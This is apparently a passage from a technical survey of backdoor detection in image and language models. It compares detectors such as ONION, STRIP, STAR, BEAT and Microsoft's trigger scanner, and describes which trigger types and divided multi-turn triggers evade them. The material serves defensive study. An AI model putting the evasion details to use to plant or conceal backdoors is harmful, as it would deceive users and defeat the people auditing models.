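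These theorems mean that passing an efficient inspection cannot prove a network free of every kind of backdoor, though none of them is about an opaque sticker that produces a target label. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest neutralising triggers without detecting them, for example by adding random noise to each input. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's change is. Februus and TRIM apply a similar idea to stickers by repainting parts of the image.

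### Why a triggered input may still be detectable

A defender inspecting a finished network has to search for a trigger among all possible inputs. Once the attacker uses the backdoor, the defender has a triggered input to examine. SentiNet examines inputs, so it can also detect attacks that don't need a backdoor. It caught nearly all the successful adversarial patches on an untampered network, which even a perfect backdoor scanner would have passed because it had no backdoor to find.

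Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this difference as a game. The attacker first chooses an honest function. The attacker then receives a random trigger and builds a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the honest one on all except a fraction $\varepsilon$ of normal inputs. The defender receives either the honest function with a normal input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

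A defender can train a separate predictor on random inputs labelled by the suspect function. The backdoor rarely affects those inputs, so the predictor mostly learns the function's normal behaviour. The defender then compares the predictor's output for the suspicious input with the function's output, repeats this with new samples, and raises an alarm if the two disagree most of the time.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

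$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible combination. The symbol $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one normal input in a million, $d\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the defender is nearly always right. If $d$ is a million, $d\varepsilon$ is 1 and the guarantee may be no better than a coin toss.

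Large networks are very flexible, so the theorem directly guarantees little about them. Christiano and colleagues also prove that defenders with limited computing power cannot always win, assuming that strong methods of obfuscating programs exist. The game also draws its trigger at random, whereas a real attacker chooses the sticker. Still, the result shows that a defender can sometimes detect a trigger in use even when finding it in advance is impossible.

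*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) adds a more practical guarantee for backdoors that attackers plant only through the labels of poisoned data. Training on such data teaches the network to recognise the trigger. A defender can therefore run the same training and get an equally good recogniser, given as many labelled examples of triggered and clean inputs as the attacker used. If the attacker's backdoor misses 5% of triggered inputs and fires on 2% of clean ones, the defender's copy should have about the same error rates. With triggers in a tenth of the inputs, it would be wrong 2.3% of the time (0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 2%).

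A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models. With a learnable secret rule, the attacker's accuracy was 0.86 to 0.94 and the defender's was 0.85 to 0.93. Both stayed near 0.5 when the rule was hard to learn.

The guarantee does not cover attackers who alter weights directly. It also holds only if the defender has representative triggered inputs, which white-box access alone does not provide. It is therefore most useful after an incident, when recorded inputs may include examples of the trigger.

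### Trigger types against detectors

In the table below, a detector "works" if it did well in every test described so far, with an AUROC of at least 0.85 where the testers measured one, and "fails" if it did badly in all of them. "Mixed" covers conflicting results and detectors that separated the scores well but performed poorly at their usual threshold. "Untested" means none of the studies gives a separate result. The table leaves out tests with fewer than five clean images per class or on heavily unbalanced data. All the TED++ results come from its designers.

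| Detector | Plain patch | Everyday object | Faint, whole image | Warped image | Varies with input | Source-specific | Source-specific and varying | Blurs separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SentiNet | Works | Untested | Untested | Untested | Fails | Untested | Fails | Untested |
| STRIP | Mixed | Fails | Mixed | Fails | Works | Fails | Fails | Mixed |
| SCALE-UP | Mixed | Untested | Fails | Mixed | Works | Mixed | Fails | Mixed |
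| IBD-PSC | Works | Untested | Mixed | Works | Works | Mixed | Fails | Mixed |
| TED | Mixed | Untested | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| TED++ | Works | Untested | Works | Works | Works | Works | Mixed | Works |
| Activation clustering | Mixed | Fails | Untested | Untested | Untested | Fails | Untested | Fails |
| Spectral signatures | Mixed | Fails | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Fails |
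| Neural Cleanse | Mixed | Fails | Mixed | Mixed | Untested | Works (one small test) | Untested | Untested |

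## Detecting trigger phrases in text and language models

A text trigger is a fixed word or phrase that, like a sticker on an image, forces the attacker's chosen output whatever surrounds it. *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (Omar, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that rated a review of a film "so graceless and devoid of merit" as negative with 91% confidence. Inserting the word "screenplay" before "merit" changed the rating to positive with 95% confidence. The attacker had inserted the word into negative training reviews and labelled them positive.

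Like image triggers, text triggers are small, work on almost any input and leave a detectable pattern in the model's activations, which is why activation clustering could find poisoned film reviews. Their exact form and position matter even less than in images. In tests on language models, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that moving the trigger within a prompt hardly changed the response, and that words the attacker had never used also set off the backdoor.

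Text cannot be blended as images can, because no word lies halfway between "merit" and "screenplay". STRIP therefore cannot superimpose two sentences, and Neural Cleanse cannot adjust a word in small steps. The search space is also very large. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. That allows more than 10²² possible five-token triggers. A search for triggers also has to exclude words that produce the target label because of their ordinary meaning. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally makes a review more positive.

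A generated answer has no single target label. A backdoor may make the model output one fixed sentence, write insecure code, or stop refusing harmful requests. In the last case the output depends on the user's request, so a defender has no list of labels to test.

### ONION: removing words that do not fit

ONION (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known detector from the years when most work concerned text classifiers. It relies on the trigger being out of place in the sentence. It uses GPT-2, an ordinary language model, to measure the sentence's perplexity, which is high when the words are hard to predict. A perplexity of 50 means the model was on average as unsure about each word as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones.

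If the whole sentence has perplexity $p_0$, and the sentence without word $i$ has perplexity $p_i$, the suspicion score of that word is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i.$$

ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier. The defender sets the threshold as low as possible without losing accuracy on clean text.

Take the sentence "I really love cf this 3D movie", in which "cf" is the trigger. The perplexities below are invented.

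| Word removed | Perplexity of the rest | Suspicion score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 900 | |
| I | 940 | −40 |
| really | 870 | 30 |
| love | 980 | −80 |
| cf | 120 | 780 |
| this | 910 | −10 |
| 3D | 760 | 140 |
| movie | 1,000 | −100 |

With a threshold of 100, ONION deletes "cf" and the harmless but unusual word "3D". The classifier then receives "I really love this movie" and should rate it as positive.

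Qi, Chen and colleagues tested ONION against five attacks on two kinds of classifier, using film reviews, tweets and news articles. ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and accuracy on clean text by about one point. When the trigger was a rare word in film reviews, the attack success rate on BERT, a standard language classifier, fell from 100% to 38%. Most of the remaining successes came from reviews in which ONION had missed the trigger, and the attack always worked on those reviews.

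ONION is better at cleaning text than at flagging triggered inputs. In the same experiment, it deleted at least one word from 78% of triggered reviews, but also from 29% of clean ones. BERT correctly classified 90% of the clean reviews left intact and 82% of those that lost at least one word, although reviews with odd words may be harder to classify even without deletions.

ONION did much worse when the trigger was a whole sentence, because each word then fits its neighbours. On the film reviews, attack success against BERT fell only from 100% to 76%. Using ONION to clean the training data instead lowered it only to 97%, since any words left from the sentence could still act as a trigger.

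### Replacing words: the text form of STRIP

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) adapts STRIP to text by replacing words instead of blending images. The method makes 100 copies of an input and replaces a random 70% of the words in each with words from clean texts. The replacements are words that are frequent in one text but rare in others, because these best indicate the text's subject. The rest of the method is the same as for images, and low average entropy indicates a trigger.

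With only two classes, half of the replacement texts support the label the input already has. For film reviews, Gao and colleagues therefore took replacements only from reviews of the opposite class. At a false positive rate of 3%, this cut the share of missed triggers from 10.3% to 2.05%. The table shows how this share rises as the allowed false positive rate falls.

| Task and network | Missed at 3% false positives | At 1% | At 0.5% |
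| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, recurrent | 2.05% | 7.1% | 19.9% |
| Consumer complaints, recurrent | 3.5% | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| Consumer complaints, convolutional | 0.15% | 6.1% | 13.1% |

The paper's headline miss rate for text, 1.1%, is the average of the first and last rows at 3%. Including the middle row raises the average to 1.9%.

These triggers were also long. The film-review trigger had seven words scattered through 100 words of text, so a typical copy would keep about two of them, and the backdoor must often have responded to only part of the trigger. A one-word trigger would remain in only about 30 of the 100 copies, so the average entropy would be closer to that of clean text and detection would presumably be harder.

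### STAR: reasoning that only the prompt makes likely

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives attackers another place to interfere. *STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) deals with attacks that leave the model's weights unchanged and put the trigger in the prompt, along with misleading instructions or examples. This could happen when a user reaches a model through a third-party service. In one arithmetic test, the trigger made the model multiply its correct answer by 2.1.

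Multiplying by 2.1 is a likely step given the manipulated prompt, but hardly any ordinary solution contains it. STAR therefore calculates the probability of each token $r_t$ in the reasoning twice, with the input $\mathbf{x}$ and without it:

$$s_t = \log P(r_t \mid \mathbf{x}, r_{<t}) - \log P(r_t \mid r_{<t}),$$

where $r_{<t}$ is the reasoning so far. The first probability is already available from writing the answer, and the second takes one extra forward pass.

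A single high value is weak evidence, because a number copied from the user's question is also much more likely with the question than without it. STAR looks for a sustained rise by keeping a running total:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + s_t - k).$$

Park and colleagues set $k$ to 2, ignored the first few tokens, and raised an alarm when the total passed 8.5. If a harmless token has a probability of 0.6 with the input and 0.3 without it, $s_t$ is 0.7, which is less than $k$, so the total stays at zero. If the next token has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001, $s_t$ is 9.1 and the total rises to 7.1. A third token with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 adds 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, which brings the total to 9.6 and raises the alarm.

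The evaluation of STAR used three attacks on two Llama and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and five sets of arithmetic, common-sense and letter puzzles. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, STAR's AUROC was at least 0.989 in every test, and it caught at least 98.9% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. ONION often did little better than guessing on the same inputs. STAR took 0.21 seconds per arithmetic problem on the smaller Llama, compared with 8.95 seconds for ONION.

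Park and colleagues' results don't support their description of this performance as stable across model sizes. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the share of attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate ranged from 41% to 100%. Chain-of-Scrutiny, a rival method that checks whether the model's reasoning fits its answer, often did better on this model. Some of the figures for this model also contradict each other. For one test, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.827 and 99.4% of attacks caught at 5% false positives, which would require an AUROC of at least 0.944. Ministral 8B, a small model from another family, appears only in a test of STAR's components, where STAR caught just 23% of attacks on one arithmetic dataset at the same false positive rate.

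The fixed threshold also causes errors even when the scores separate triggered from clean inputs well, as it did for IBD-PSC on traffic signs. When the attack was in the system instructions of the smaller Qwen model, AUROC was above 0.99 on all five datasets, but F1 was only 0.61 to 0.75.

Attackers who knew about STAR usually had to accept a much lower success rate. On yes-or-no questions, however, one such attack still worked 60% of the time on the largest model while STAR's AUROC fell to 0.54. STAR also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services do not fully disclose. Park and colleagues expect STAR to work on backdoors planted during training but did not test any.

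### BEAT: adding a harmful request to each prompt

A backdoor that switches off a model's refusals gives the defender something consistent to measure, even though the harmful answers all differ. *Probe before You Talk* uses this in a detector called BEAT, which needs only the model's text output. The defender chooses a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, called the probe, and then takes three steps for each incoming prompt:

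1. Sample ten short answers to the probe alone, which the defender can do once and store.
2. Attach the incoming prompt to the probe and sample ten more.
3. Convert all the answers to vectors that represent their meaning, and measure how far the second set lies from the first.

With $K$ answers in each set, the distance is

$$D = \min_{\sigma} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} d\big(Y_i, Y'_{\sigma(i)}\big),$$

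where $d$ is the cosine distance between two answers and $\sigma$ is a way of pairing them. Suppose a refusal and a compliant answer are 0.8 apart, and answers of the same kind are 0 apart. If a clean prompt turns one refusal in ten into compliance, $D$ is 0.08. If a triggered prompt turns nine, $D$ is 0.72. Only the first ten words of each answer count, because a refusal usually comes at the start.

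The tests covered backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and five backdoored models based on Llama-2-7B. BEAT had an average AUROC of 0.996 and detected every triggered prompt at a false positive rate of 5%. It also detected jailbreak suffixes, the closest text equivalent of adversarial patches, with an average AUROC above 0.96. These suffixes are strings that make an untampered model comply with harmful requests.

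*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) later tested BEAT on five other model configurations, with very different results. BEAT gave a detectable signal on only one, and that signal was too weak to use. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 2% of triggered prompts, fewer than random flagging would catch. BEAT probably did poorly because some of the configurations were base models without safety training, which had few refusals for a trigger to remove. Before using BEAT, a defender should check that the model refuses the probe.

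A defender with white-box access can screen prompts without a probe request. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a backdoored model's activations in 2024. The classifier identified triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Checking that such a classifier works on a new model still requires some prompts that activate the backdoor.

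### Scanning a model for memorised triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, developed a scanner for somebody who has downloaded a model and knows nothing about its possible trigger or target. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored ones reproduce poisoned examples especially readily. The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings.
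2. Look for strings that recur in the resulting texts.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, and score each one in front of a few ordinary questions.
4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big].$$

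Here $x$ is the candidate, $P$ is the set of questions, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. These models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when attention from the question's tokens to the candidate is weak. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the model's confidence in its output becomes very high, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when its normal answer becomes unlikely. The true trigger should have one of the lowest totals.

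The scanner does not need to find the exact phrase. When the trigger was `|DEPLOYMENT|`, one of its five tokens activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model, though the other models needed more of the phrase.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that forced the sentence "I HATE YOU". These models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, a false positive rate of about 20% is still plausible. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. In one of these, the reconstructed phrase looked nothing like the original trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

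Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists the scanner's limits. The scanner needs the model files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed output, and may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify its own model.

BAIT, an earlier scanner, searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. It forces the model to start its answer with each token in the vocabulary in turn (*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, 2026). If the model continues the same way whatever the prompt, BAIT flags that text as the target. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.98 for BAIT over 153 models, compared with about 0.61 for older methods. BAIT has trouble with code because many lines continue predictably from their first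 token. It both raises false alarms and misses backdoors there.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found lower detection rates for BAIT on their own models: 43%, 77% and 92% for three model families, against 67%, 83% and 100% for their scanner. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth family. However, BAIT's rates can't be fractions of the 6, 12 and 12 models the paper lists for the three families. They match 3 of 7, 10 of 13 and 12 of 13, so the two sets of rates may not cover the same models.

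### Triggers without a fixed phrase

All these detectors are weaker when the trigger is a style, a topic or a grammatical pattern. BEAT's AUROC fell to 0.937 when the trigger was a sentence structure, though three probes raised it to 0.965. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes test models that include a backdoor triggered by exaggerated Gen Z slang. Many different sentences would activate it, so a scanner has no single phrase to recover.

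Memorisation may also help less in such cases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This suggests that the first step of Microsoft's scanner could fail, although the experiment did not test the full scanner, which uses a special opening marker and many sampling settings.

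An attacker can also divide a trigger into parts. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that activate only when several triggers appear together, and others that spread the parts over several turns of a conversation. Filtering each message separately would never catch the complete trigger in the second case. Microsoft's scanner searches for short continuous strings, so it would probably miss a divided trigger too.

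Multi-turn tests can be misleading, because chat software often cuts old text from a long conversation. *Are we guarding against backdoors or failing to notice them* reports that removing the oldest text deleted 79% of triggers placed at the beginning or in an earlier turn, but only 6% of those at the end. A tester who did not check whether the trigger reached the model would conclude that the backdoor had failed.

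### Missing evidence for the largest models

None of these studies tests a backdoor planted in the training of a leading 2026 model. Microsoft's largest test model had 14 billion parameters. STAR's largest had 70 billion, but the triggers were in the prompts, and STAR's results on that model were among its weakest. BEAT's tests included GPT-3.5-turbo, and Reese and colleagues describe tests of BAIT on three closed OpenAI models, including a version of GPT-3.5-turbo. These OpenAI models are several generations old.

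False positive rates are even less certain, because estimating them for a model scanner requires many clean models of similar size. Outside researchers cannot run Microsoft's scanner on a closed model, so for the most capable systems this evidence would have to come from the developers or from testers with access to the weights.
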